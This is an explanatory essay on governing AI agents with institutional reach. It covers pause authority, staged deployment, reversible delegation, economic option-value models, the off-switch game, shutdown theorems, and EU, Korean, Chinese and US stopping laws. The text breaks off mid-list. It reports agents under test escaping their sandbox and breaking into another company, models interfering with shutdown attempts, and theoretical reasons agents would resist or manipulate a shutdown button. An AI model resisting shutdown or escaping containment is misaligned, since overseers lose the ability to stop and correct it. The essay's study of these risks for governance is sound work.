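# Governing AI systems that can affect institutions: pause authority, staged deployment and reversible delegation

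## What it means to give an AI system authority and take it back

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as software, accounts or payments. For example, an agent asked to renew an insurance policy compares the offers, fills in the form and pays. In *The Law of Stop*, a law professor's study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, Perez (2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by this direct access to tools. Agents vary in how autonomous they are. Some only propose an action for a person to approve, while others run continuously unless a person overrides them.

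Many agents run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One example is Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers in June 2026. For governance, a system's institutional reach matters more than how capable the model is. Institutional reach is the ability to change what an organisation, market or public body does, and not only what one user reads. A system that decides who gets housing support has far more of it than a chatbot that explains the rules.

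### A benefits agency and its agent

Suppose a public agency pays a benefit to people on low incomes. It buys an AI agent that reads each claim, checks it against tax and bank records, decides the amount and sends the money. Before the launch, the agency tested the agent on past claims, and it decided 98% of them correctly. Based on that result, the agency now lets the agent decide 10,000 claims a week. If the agent is as accurate on new claims as it was in the test, about 200 of those decisions are wrong each week, and the overall accuracy score doesn't show which ones.

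The agency and its numbers are invented, but parts of the arrangement exist. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) reports that machines now handle "auto-adjudication" at the Kansas labor department, leaving staff the cases that need judgement, though it is unclear how much the machines settle alone. In June 2026, the chief AI officer of the US Social Security Administration said AI agents were ready for use, provided that agencies test them constantly. He also warned, according to MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief*, that agents can do things nobody expects.

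Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that picks out claims for review under Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes. A spokesperson said in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* that staff will always make the decisions on those claims, so the department would not go as far as the invented agency does.

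For the hypothetical agency, we need to know who granted the agent its power, who can halt it, what happens to payments it has already sent, and whether the claimants accepted the arrangement.

### Can it, may it, and who can stop it

The accuracy test provides evidence about whether the agent can do the task. Whether it is permitted to do the task and who can stop it are separate questions, which people tend to overlook when the test score is good.

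*ARC* (2026), a governance design for robots, treats capability as a property of the system and permission as a relation between the system and its setting. Being able to work unattended in a warehouse does not give a robot permission to do so in a care home, even though the robot itself has not changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives a finance example in which an agent in the role of research analyst may be able to prepare a valid broker order but has no authority to place one. Telling the agent that it is only an analyst is not enough to enforce this limit, because instructions only influence what a model proposes. Something outside the model has to decide which proposals go through.

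Ability still matters, since an agency that authorised an incapable agent would be negligent. But greater ability is also a reason to ask for more evidence. The *ARC* design raises the burden of proof as autonomy increases, because a system that acts alone for long stretches can do more harm before anyone notices.

A public body's permission has to come from law. In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a benefit decision to be made by an officer or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". Later amendments extended this rule to the 2012 Act behind Universal Credit. Where a contractor could lawfully make the decision, the contractor may be the person responsible for the computer. A British version of the agency could therefore trace its authority from Parliament, through the minister, to whoever is responsible for the computer, and the accuracy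 score would play no part in granting that authority.

The extent of the grant is open to argument. The barristers' magazine Counsel argued in 2025 that the section presumes human responsibility, so a fully automated process with little oversight may breach the statute or amount to unlawful delegation. This is a lawyers' view and not a ruling, but it shows that the officer is responsible in name only if nobody at the agency understands the agent well enough to answer for it.

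Law is also only one part of social authorisation. A system is socially authorised to hold a given power when the law permits it, fair procedures are followed and the people affected accept it. For the benefits agent, a statute, a hearing for claimants before launch and a working right of appeal would together go some way towards this.

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked people in the United States and Britain to choose between officials and AI. British respondents answered on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as staff, the average was 45.4, a slight preference for people. Across all the trade-offs between speed and accuracy, Universal Credit claimants were 5.7 points more averse to the AI than everyone else. Non-claimants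 overestimated claimants' support for the AI by 4.2 points, even though the researchers paid for good guesses. These gaps are modest and the choices were hypothetical, but a poll of the general public on using AI in welfare would mostly count people who will never depend on it and who misjudge the views of those who do.

### Technical and institutional control

Pause authority is the recognised power to halt the training, release or operation of an AI system. The agency's head of payments holds it if the rules let her suspend the agent. Pause authority is external when someone other than the developer or operator holds it, such as a court that can order the suspension over her objection.

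*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control of an AI system from institutional control. People have technical control if they can monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control also requires that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should be stopped.

Suppose a caseworker at the benefits agency notices on Tuesday that the agent is refusing everyone whose bank has changed the layout of its statements. She has no authority to stop it. The director does, but reads about the problem in Friday's report, several thousand decisions later. The off switch works all week, and an engineer at the supplier could use it on Tuesday afternoon, but his firm earns a fee for every claim the agent processes.

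Technical control can also fail on its own, as in July 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI broke out of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to hold them. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that their argument assumes technical control. Perez is warier of separating technical from legal control too sharply, because legal judgement can operate only within the limits of what engineers have made stoppable. For any stop, he asks what people can interrupt, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. The last question adds to the list of information, authority, independence and time. Claimants will often be the first to know that the agent has gone wrong, but an agency with clear internal lines of authority may still have no way to treat their complaints as evidence.

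Rosenbacke and colleagues list what an outsider would need to see to tell whether institutional control exists: a named decision owner, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. They call an untested stop "a claim, not a fact". Many public bodies have not documented even an untested stop. In a survey of US federal agencies reported by GovExec (2026), 84% of respondents said that their agencies had documented escalation policies, but only 29% said the same of "kill switch" procedures. The figures are rough, since the survey's summary sheet carries the name of the software vendor ServiceNow and recommends a single oversight platform. The gap is still wide, and it means that an official may report a concern to a superior who has no documented procedure for stopping the system.

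The same distinction explains a dispute about the embedded evaluator, an outside examiner with continuing, employee-level access inside an AI developer. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to admitting such examiners. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome the access but say it falls short of bank supervision, the model Anthropic invoked, because a bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for income and can order the bank to stop. An evaluator who can only look, warn and publish gives others better information, but the company keeps control.

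### Halting training, release and operation

"Pausing AI" may refer to any of three acts, with different people in charge of each.

Halting training means no longer building or improving a model. The developer does this, and no customer loses a service, but copies already in use carry on as before. Halting a release means withholding a finished model, or its next version, from users who do not yet have it. This is easier where the developer or operator uses staged deployment, which means releasing the model in steps, each with limited users or permissions, a period of observation and a test for moving on. The benefits agency might have spent three months having the agent draft decisions for officers to sign, then let it pay small claims unaided, then larger ones. It could have made a fixed error rate the condition for each move and declined to go further at any step.

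Halting a running system is harder, because people already rely on it and it has work in progress. Perez compares this to shutting down a process plant, where trained operators close things down in order because an abrupt shutdown can cause the chemical release it was meant to prevent. If the agency cuts its agent off halfway through a payment run, only some claimants will have their rent money. A safe stop completes or cancels the batch and passes the queue to staff, so the agency needs to have kept enough people who remember how to assess a claim. A milder option is to stop using the agent for decisions but keep it running as a drafting aid.

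Reopening conditions are what must be shown before a halted system may run again. In the case of the bank statements, the agency might require the agent to produce correct results on every claim it wrongly refused, checked by someone other than the supplier. If the conditions aren't fixed in advance, pressure to clear the backlog will determine when the system restarts.

No single body holds all these powers. The agency can suspend its own agent but has no say over how the underlying model is trained. The supplier or a government can withdraw that model. When a US directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all customers in June 2026, any agency whose agent ran on them would have lost it through no decision of its own.

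### Taking authority back

Reversible delegation is a grant of authority that can be withdrawn in practice, with its effects undone or contained as far as possible. Whether a grant is reversible depends largely on how the agency words it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends permissions that name the resource, the allowed operation, the limits on value, the expiry date, the approval required and whether the agent may pass the permission on. An agent that receives authority from another agent should never get more than the original principal meant to give. The benefits agent, for example, might be allowed to pay one specified benefit until 31 March, with an officer's approval required for payments above £500 a claim and no right to pass the permission to other agents. A general login to the payments system would be simpler to set up but far harder to take back.

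Organisations also lose track of the authority they have granted. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare an agent to an instruction that keeps running after the person who gave it has moved on. They propose a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. They cite a vendor's survey, while warning about its quality. It found that 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents in operation, and only a fifth had a set procedure for taking agents out of service.

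When such a register extends beyond a single organisation, it becomes part of a monitored ecosystem, a setting in which many AI agents act and someone records their identities, actions and incidents in order to be able to intervene. The agency would need a monitored ecosystem once claimants used their own agents to file claims and landlords used theirs to chase rent.

Revocation means withdrawing a grant. When the head of payments cancels the agent's access to the payments system, the agent cannot send any more payments, but last week's 200 wrong decisions still stand. Those require compensation, which is a later action, such as recovering a wrong payment, that offsets an effect that cannot be undone.

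Whether compensation is possible depends on rules unrelated to AI. Under the DWP's *Overpayments* guidance, the department can recover any Universal Credit overpayment from the claimant, even one caused entirely by its own mistake. It can ordinarily deduct up to 15% of the household's standard allowance, or more if the household earns above a set level, and it does not usually pursue sums of £65 or less. But for the state pension, pension credit and child benefit, the charity CPAG (2026) explains that the authorities can recover an overpayment only if the claimant misrepresented or failed to disclose something, so they normally cannot recover money lost through official error.

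The same faulty agent's errors would therefore be largely reversible in one benefit and hardly at all in another. "Reversible" here means only that the agency can correct its accounts. A Universal Credit claimant who was overpaid through no fault of their own has to repay the money out of a subsistence income. Someone whom the agent wrongly refused may have lost their flat by the time they receive the arrears in full.

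### Kinds of evidence

An agency that wanted to prove its agent was under control would need several kinds of evidence, because each covers only part of the problem. Formal models, such as proofs about when a goal-directed system will resist being switched off, hold for every system that fits their assumptions, but someone still has to check whether this agent does. Legal texts establish who may order a stop. Evidence about whether that person would ever do so comes from case reports and release records, which are few and mostly written by the companies involved.

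Engineering designs can show that a permission could expire on time, but often no public body has yet tried this on a live payments system. Studies of organisations that came to depend on automation offer years of observed behaviour, but mostly with older software that could not plan around its overseers. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a similar limit in the fifty older safeguards they collected, from referees to bank supervisors, which they say offer principles but prove nothing about frontier AI.

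Incident data come closest to a count of failures. Perez reviewed about 1,400 reported harms, but this collection will miss systems that were stopped before they hurt anyone and errors that nobody recognised. Surveys and experiments record what people say they would accept, usually from systems they have no experience of.

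## Formal models of waiting, learning and switching off

The benefits agency must choose whether to launch its agent now or wait until it knows more. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, starting with decisions about land. An owner who leaves a forest standing can still clear it later, but can't get the same forest back after clearing it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, worked out the value of keeping that choice open when the owner expects to learn more in the meantime. Economists call this the option value or, in environmental work, the quasi-option value.

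### A launch in two periods

Suppose the agent earns the agency 10 in each of two periods, through saved staff time and quicker payments. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful in a way the tests missed, and a harmful agent loses 100 in the second period instead of earning 10. Between the two periods, the agency finds out whether the agent is harmful.

If the agency can never withdraw the agent, launching now is worth 10 + (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 100) = −2. If it waits, it earns nothing in the first period and launches in the second only if the agent has turned out to be safe, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it launches now and can withdraw a harmful agent at a loss of 5, the launch is worth 10 + (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 5) = 17. Waiting is therefore better than an irreversible launch, but a launch the agency can reverse at a small loss is better than either, because the agency collects the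 first period's benefit and avoids nearly all of the harm.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives the option value by comparing two ways of valuing the wait. An agency that forgets it will learn something works with averages. A launch in the second period is worth −12 on average, so the agency plans never to launch and values waiting at 0. An agency that expects to learn picks the better action in each case and only then takes the average, which gives 8. Writing E for an average weighted by probability, the difference is:

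option value = E[max(value of launching, 0)] − max(E[value of launching], 0) = 8 − 0 = 8

This is never negative, because someone who chooses after learning the truth can do at least as well as someone who chooses before. It also doesn't depend on the agency disliking risk.

With a 20% chance of harm, even the forgetful agency avoids the irreversible launch, because its value, −2, is less than 0. With a 15% chance, the launch is worth 3.5, so the forgetful agency goes ahead, although waiting is worth 8.5. In this example, the agency makes this mistake whenever the chance of harm is between 10% and about 18%.

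An irreversible action can still be the better choice. If people badly needed the service and the first period were worth 25, an irreversible launch would be worth 13 and waiting would still be worth 8. In a passage quoted in *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985), Arrow and Fisher say that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which the decision-maker then weighs against the costs as usual.

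The effect may also be small in practice. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about the forest's value.

The early results covered all-or-nothing choices, or benefits that rise in proportion to scale. An agency can also launch a system in part, and some later economists thought the case for keeping options open often failed when partial choices like this were possible. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the case holds in most such settings, including one where a firm can undo part of its investment at a cost.

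### When only use reveals the harm

The value of 8 for waiting assumes that the agency will learn the truth whether or not it launches. That is plausible for some faults. For example, an auditor could rerun old claims and find that the agent misreads certain bank statements. Other faults may appear only in use, such as when claimants start to write their claims in whatever way gets them past the agent. If only use reveals the harm, an agency that waits knows no more in the second period than in the first. It never launches, and waiting is worth 0.

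| Choice | Value if the truth arrives anyway | Value if only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch with no way to withdraw | −2 | −2 |
| Wait one period | 8 | 0 |
| Launch, withdraw at a cost of 5 | 17 | 17 |
| Launch, withdraw after half the harm | 7 | 7 |
| Irreversible pilot on a tenth of claims | 7 | 7 |

In the fourth row, withdrawal is slow. Half of the harm occurs before the agency removes the agent, so withdrawal costs 55 instead of 5, and launching is worth slightly less than waiting if the agency would learn the truth anyway. The same is true if withdrawal is prompt but costs more than 50. If the agency can discover the harm only by using the agent, launching remains the better choice until withdrawal costs 90. An agency whose staff have forgotten how to assess claims could reach either threshold without noticing.

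In the pilot, the agency earns 1 in the first period. If the agent is safe, the agency then extends it to all claims; otherwise it loses 10 on the tenth of claims it cannot take back. When the agency would learn nothing by waiting, this small irreversible step is much better than doing nothing.

Fisher and Hanemann accept that learning through use strengthens the case for some development, but they question whether use is the only source of information. For environmental damage they thought it usually wasn't, because biologists can study a forest's plants without anyone felling it. They also ask how much use it takes to learn the truth. The pilot in the table is worth 7 only if a tenth of the claims is certain to expose the harm. If it exposed the harm half the time, a clean result would still leave an 11% chance of harm, which is too high to justify going further, and the pilot would be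 worth slightly less than nothing. The case for a pilot therefore depends on how many safe trials a stage needs.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm adopting AI, which has the same three choices of deploying, piloting or waiting. A pilot costs a limited amount and teaches the firm things about its own organisation that waiting would not. But a series of steps counts as an option only if the firm has a credible right to continue, a limit on its losses and a real decision to make later. A pilot that ministers have already promised to expand does not meet the last condition.

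### How fast a whole economy should adopt

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend this reasoning from one agency to an entire economy. Every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may bring a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. After a disaster, each sector that has switched has a fixed chance of being unable to go back. They suggest secondary education as an example, since schools may be unable to remove chatbots even once teachers know that chatbots harm learning.

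Two assumptions affect the results. Damage rises in proportion to the technology's capability, so a better system does more harm when it goes wrong. Society also learns about the risk only from the passage of time, regardless of how many sectors use the technology, and each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming.

A sector should then switch when

gain from switching now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

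Here μ is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if it is, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The loss includes the lasting damage and the output the old technology would have produced.

Initially, only sectors where little can go wrong pass this test. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and more dangerous sectors follow, slowly at first and then faster. In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20% and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. The updating rule gives a μ of about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Half of the sectors that switch would be unable to switch back after a disaster. The best path then takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old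 one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. Faster growth makes the damage grow faster too, and it makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay loses relatively little. The result holds only when potential damage is large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

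The length of the delay depends mainly on η, the share of adopters that could not switch back. If every sector could switch back, η and the right-hand side would both be zero, and each sector should adopt the technology as soon as it beat the old one. The decades of delay in the example therefore follow from a guess that half of adopters would be stuck. Acemoglu and Lensman say there is huge uncertainty about the values that determine the best path.

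Private firms in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order, since the most harmful uses can be the most profitable. A single tax on all sectors slows adoption but cannot change the order. To change it, Acemoglu and Lensman propose letting low-damage sectors choose freely while barring high-damage ones until a set date. Benefit payments would probably count as high-damage, since a wrongful refusal can seriously harm a claimant.

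### Learning by doing and the cost of delay

Acemoglu and Lensman concede that society might learn something from early use in a few sectors, which would favour experiments. They add that faster adoption may be the best policy if regulation can prevent misuse. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that learns about a technology both by using it (learning by doing) and as time passes (learning by waiting). In each period the firm decides how far to scale the technology up, and it can never scale back down. A regulator knows no more than the firm, and possibly much less, and is unsure how much the firm stands to gain from taking risks.

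Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on the scale of the technology at each date that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The firm pays nothing below the cap, and the regulator forbids any growth above it. The proof relies on the firm being more willing to take risks than society is. If even such a firm chooses to go slower than the cap, perhaps because it has privately learned something worrying, society gains at least as much from that caution as the firm does. The regulator therefore never has to push the firm to go faster. When the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is also the only rule with this worst-case guarantee that the regulator will still have reason to follow later.

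Nobody in this model can reverse the technology, so it has little bearing on an AI agent that an agency can withdraw. It also doesn't determine where the cap should be or who should set it. Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that the 2023 open letter asking for a halt to giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not done significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The break-in weakens their claim about harm but arguably supports their claim about learning, because people learned about the danger by running the agents.

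Delay can also carry risks. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that divides its computing power between serving customers, making its AI more capable, and safety research. Catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, can come from running the current system or from moving to a stronger one. The first risk builds up every month, while the second depends on the size of the step. Pausing development avoids the second risk, but the first continues. The extra months help only if researchers use them to find better protection.

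Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a deadline for development. In his scenario, the most advanced model would carry about 57 times the permitted risk without protection, and researchers using all the company's computing power would need at least 17 months to bring the risk down to the ceiling. Development can last at most 30 months before a rival catches up. Both promises can therefore hold only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

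A policy that puts safety research first and development second leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe if safety research is just productive enough for that policy to work, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers also lose 13% of the value of five years of services, and everything they would have received in the first two years. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the smallest loss under such a policy is only 4.1% of the five-year value. The scenario's numbers come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. A regulator can use the calculation to see that this is the unknown that matters most, but not to decide how long to wait.

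### The off-switch game

In all these models, a person decides and the technology has no influence on the decision. That assumption is reasonable for a forest or a factory, but an AI agent might be able to influence whether anyone switches it off.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) asked when an agent would want to leave a decision to a human. The agent is considering an action whose value to the human is U, which the human knows but the agent can only estimate. The agent can act at once, which is worth E[U] on average, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait. The human then allows the action if U is positive and switches the agent off otherwise, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average.

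max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average is at least as large as both the value of acting, E[U], and the value of switching off, 0. The agent's gain from deferring is E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0), which has the same form as the option value of waiting. Deferring to the human benefits the agent in the same way that waiting benefited the forest owner.

If the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that U is 10 and a 40% chance that it is −20, the expected value of acting is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Switching off has a value of 0, and deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

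Suppose the human makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. The human allows a good action nine times out of ten, which adds 5.4, and lets a bad one through one time in ten, which subtracts 0.8. Deferring is then worth 4.6, and it remains the best choice until the human is wrong about 43% of the time.

The result is more fragile when the agent is confident. An agent that is 99% sure that U is 10 expects 9.7 from acting at once and 8.89 from asking a human who errs 10% of the time. With these payoffs, the agent stops deferring once it is about 95% confident. This is a problem because a human most needs to stop an agent that is confident but mistaken.

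The game also leaves out the human's time. If each question reduced the payoff by 5, deferring to the fallible human in the first example would be worth −0.4, and the agent would do better to switch itself off. An official who had to rule on 10,000 claims a week would be slow and error-prone.

The proof's most important assumption is that the agent wants only what is good for the human and is unsure what that is. If the supplier trained the benefits agent to settle as many claims as possible, the proof does not show that the agent has any reason to defer to anyone.

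### Theorems about shutdown

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley considers agents with goals of their own. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise does its job well. His three theorems show that agents meeting some conditions that seem harmless will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. Roughly, the conditions are that the agent can compare any two outcomes, ranks them consistently, doesn't change its rankings when other options appear, and prefers better odds of getting what it wants.

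A simplified case shows why this is hard to avoid. The agent will leave the button alone only if it is indifferent between being shut down and carrying on. Suppose it is indifferent between a shutdown and settling 100 claims. A competent agent prefers settling 101 claims to settling 100, so it must also prefer settling 101 to a shutdown. It then has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button if it expects to settle 101 claims, and a reason to get the button pressed if it expects to settle only 99. Thornley also proves that more patient agents, which give more weight to the distant future, will sacrifice more to influence whether the button is pressed.

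The theorems' conclusion may not hold for an agent that violates one of their conditions. Thornley's own work is on agents that have no preference between some outcomes. This differs from indifference because slightly improving one of the outcomes doesn't make the agent prefer it. It is an open question whether developers can reliably train capable agents to lack preferences in this way.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, reached a more encouraging result about a narrower problem. Their example is a robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch more valuable ones from outside. When it rains, a person stops the robot and carries it in. The robot might learn that going outside brings less reward, and start to avoid it even on dry days. Orseau and Armstrong proved that some learning methods don't have this problem. In Q-learning, the robot estimates the value of each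 action by assuming it will take the best available action next, so being carried indoors does not distort its estimates in the long run. The related method Sarsa, which learns from what the robot actually does next, needs a small change to avoid the problem.

Their proof assumes that the robot keeps exploring all its options and that interruptions never completely prevent it from doing so. The proof concerns what a system learns from past interruptions. A system that understands its situation more generally could still work out that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task.

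It isn't clear how well any of these assumptions describe current AI agents, whose developers don't write down a set of preferences for them. In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Perez reviewed roughly 130 sources and found real engineering progress on systems that resist being stopped, but no robust solution. Resistance would also change the calculation for the benefits agency. If a harmful agent defeated half of the attempts to withdraw it, launching would be worth 7.5 instead of 17, slightly less than waiting when the truth will emerge anyway.

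## What laws and bills say about who may order a stop

Perez introduces the four questions he asks of any stopping rule with one of the simplest examples, the red button beside an escalator. The button stops the moving steps, anyone present may press it, visible danger justifies pressing it, and nobody needs expert knowledge to recognise that danger. Even this arrangement can fail. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and died ten days later. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked button.

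It is hard to say what to interrupt to stop an AI agent. The benefits agency's agent might be a program on one firm's server that calls a model on another firm's servers and sends instructions to the payments system. Perez lists six places where someone could halt such an agent: the model, the connections to its tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Each halt leaves something running or unfinished. If the model provider stops answering requests, payments the agent has already ordered may still go out. If the agency cuts off one tool, the program may try another.

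Perez examined forty laws, treaties, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in only seven: the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two Chinese regulations, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. This proportion understates how common such requirements are, because the forty include thirteen state laws on companion chatbots and nine technical standards or voluntary frameworks. Without those, the count is seven of eighteen.

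The survey also leaves out general law. Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, so claimants would have to rely on ordinary administrative law, under which a court could still stop the benefits agent.

| Provision | Who may order or make the stop | What stops | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The person assigned to oversee the system | The running system | None stated in the article |
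| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The organisation using the system | Its own use | Reason to think that normal use may create a risk |
| EU AI Act, Articles 79 and 82 | National authority | Availability on the market, or use through a recall | The authority finds a risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Availability of a general-purpose model | The Commission considers it necessary |
| Korea, Informatization Act, Article 60 | Head of any central government agency | The running system | Imminent harm to life or body |
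| Korea, AI Act, Article 40 | Science minister | A company's unlawful provision of AI | An investigation finds a violation |
| Vietnam, AI law, Article 12 | Developer, provider or state agency | The running system | A serious incident |
| China, 2023 generative AI rules | Provider or regulator | Illegal content, or the service | Illegal content, or a serious or uncorrected violation |
| China, 2026 rules on human-like AI | Provider or regulator | The service | A major security threat, or an uncorrected violation |
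| California, AI Transparency Act | Provider | One licensee's use | The licensee has disabled the labelling of AI content |

None of the seven laws specifies the order in which an agent's parts should stop, or who may authorise a restart and on what evidence. Only the Chinese rules of 2026 require anyone to keep records when a service stops. The California law's requirement is binding but narrow. A provider has 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer who has disabled the labelling, but the same system keeps running for everyone else.

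### The European stop button

If the benefits agency were in an EU country, the AI Act would class its agent as high-risk because it decides who is eligible for public benefits. Under Article 14(4)(e), the supplier would have to give the agency's overseer a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts the agent in a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state, so it's unclear whether the agent should finish a payment run or cancel it.

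No public authority may press this button. Under Article 26(5), the agency must itself suspend the agent if it has reason to think that the agent, used according to its instructions, may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the supplier and the national market surveillance authority, the body that polices unsafe products. Perez calls such a trigger "self-judging". The supplier writes the instructions, the agency decides whether it has reason to suspect a danger, and the Act gives the agency no independent means of checking.

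The national authority can intervene if the agency and the supplier do nothing. Under Article 79, it can require them to correct, withdraw or recall the agent within a set period, normally no longer than 15 working days, and can then impose restrictions itself. Article 82 extends its powers to a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system's use, so the authority can eventually stop an agent that is already running. At 200 wrong decisions a week, the agent could make another 600 in those 15 working days.

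Claimants have a right to an explanation of the agent's role in a decision, and they can complain to the authority, which only has to take the complaint into account. An organisation that uses a system knows more than the provider about how the system performs in practice, but that knowledge obliges it only to suspend its own use and notify others, and it has no say in whether the system keeps running elsewhere.

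Legal responsibility can also move away from whoever controls the system technically. If the agency put its own name on the agent or substantially modified it, the agency would take on the supplier's legal duties for that system. The original supplier might still run the software, but it would owe the agency only cooperation, information and reasonable technical access. The Act ties these obligations to showing that the system complies, not to stopping it.

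Most of these provisions are not yet binding. In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties on high-risk systems, including those in Articles 14 and 26, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which many agents run on, took effect in August 2026. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model and demand access to it. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by raising an alert, but it cannot itself compel access or action. Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the Act calls this a request, a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Article 93 power concerns the model's availability on the market, and Perez found no other binding provision aimed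 at the general-purpose model itself.

### Korea's emergency shutdown

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization comes closer to granting an emergency power. The head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless they have a good reason not to.

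This trigger doesn't depend on the company's opinion of its own system. Perez found only one other risk trigger like it, in Vietnam's transitional rules for older systems. The trigger is also narrow, since a wrongly refused benefit would probably not qualify unless the claimant was in immediate physical danger.

The law containing the Korean clause lets the science minister recommend, but not require, that companies build a shutdown function, so an official might order a shutdown that the company has no way to carry out. Because every central agency holds the power to order one, no particular agency has to prepare to use it. Korea's newer AI Act, in force since January 2026, does not solve this, because the minister can order a company to end a violation of its safety duties only after an investigation.

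### American reporting laws

The United States has mostly asked developers for information. Executive Order 14,409, signed in June 2026, directs officials to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a frontier model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The section that sets up the scheme explicitly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Preclearance would require a developer to get permission before release. The order names several officials responsible for AI security but does not specify who may halt a system. A week later, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

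California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to report critical safety incidents. The ordinary deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Under both laws, a developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Perez points out that neither law specifies what the recipient should do with a report or ensures that the recipient has the expertise and legal authority to intervene.

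SB 53 doesn't cover many incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have materialised. The statute itself also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

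### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. Perez describes it as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system that is already operating.

The bill applies to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. A company is covered if it runs such a system or a product built on it, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The benefits agency earns nothing from its agent, so an order would go to the company providing the underlying model.

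The revenue test is based on the previous year's revenue, so a company with a powerful model but few customers would not meet it. If the test applies to each model separately, a new model from an established company might not meet it either. The Secretary of Homeland Security could correct this, since the bill requires the Secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

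Covered companies would have to maintain four technical abilities:

- stopping inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs
- ending users' access
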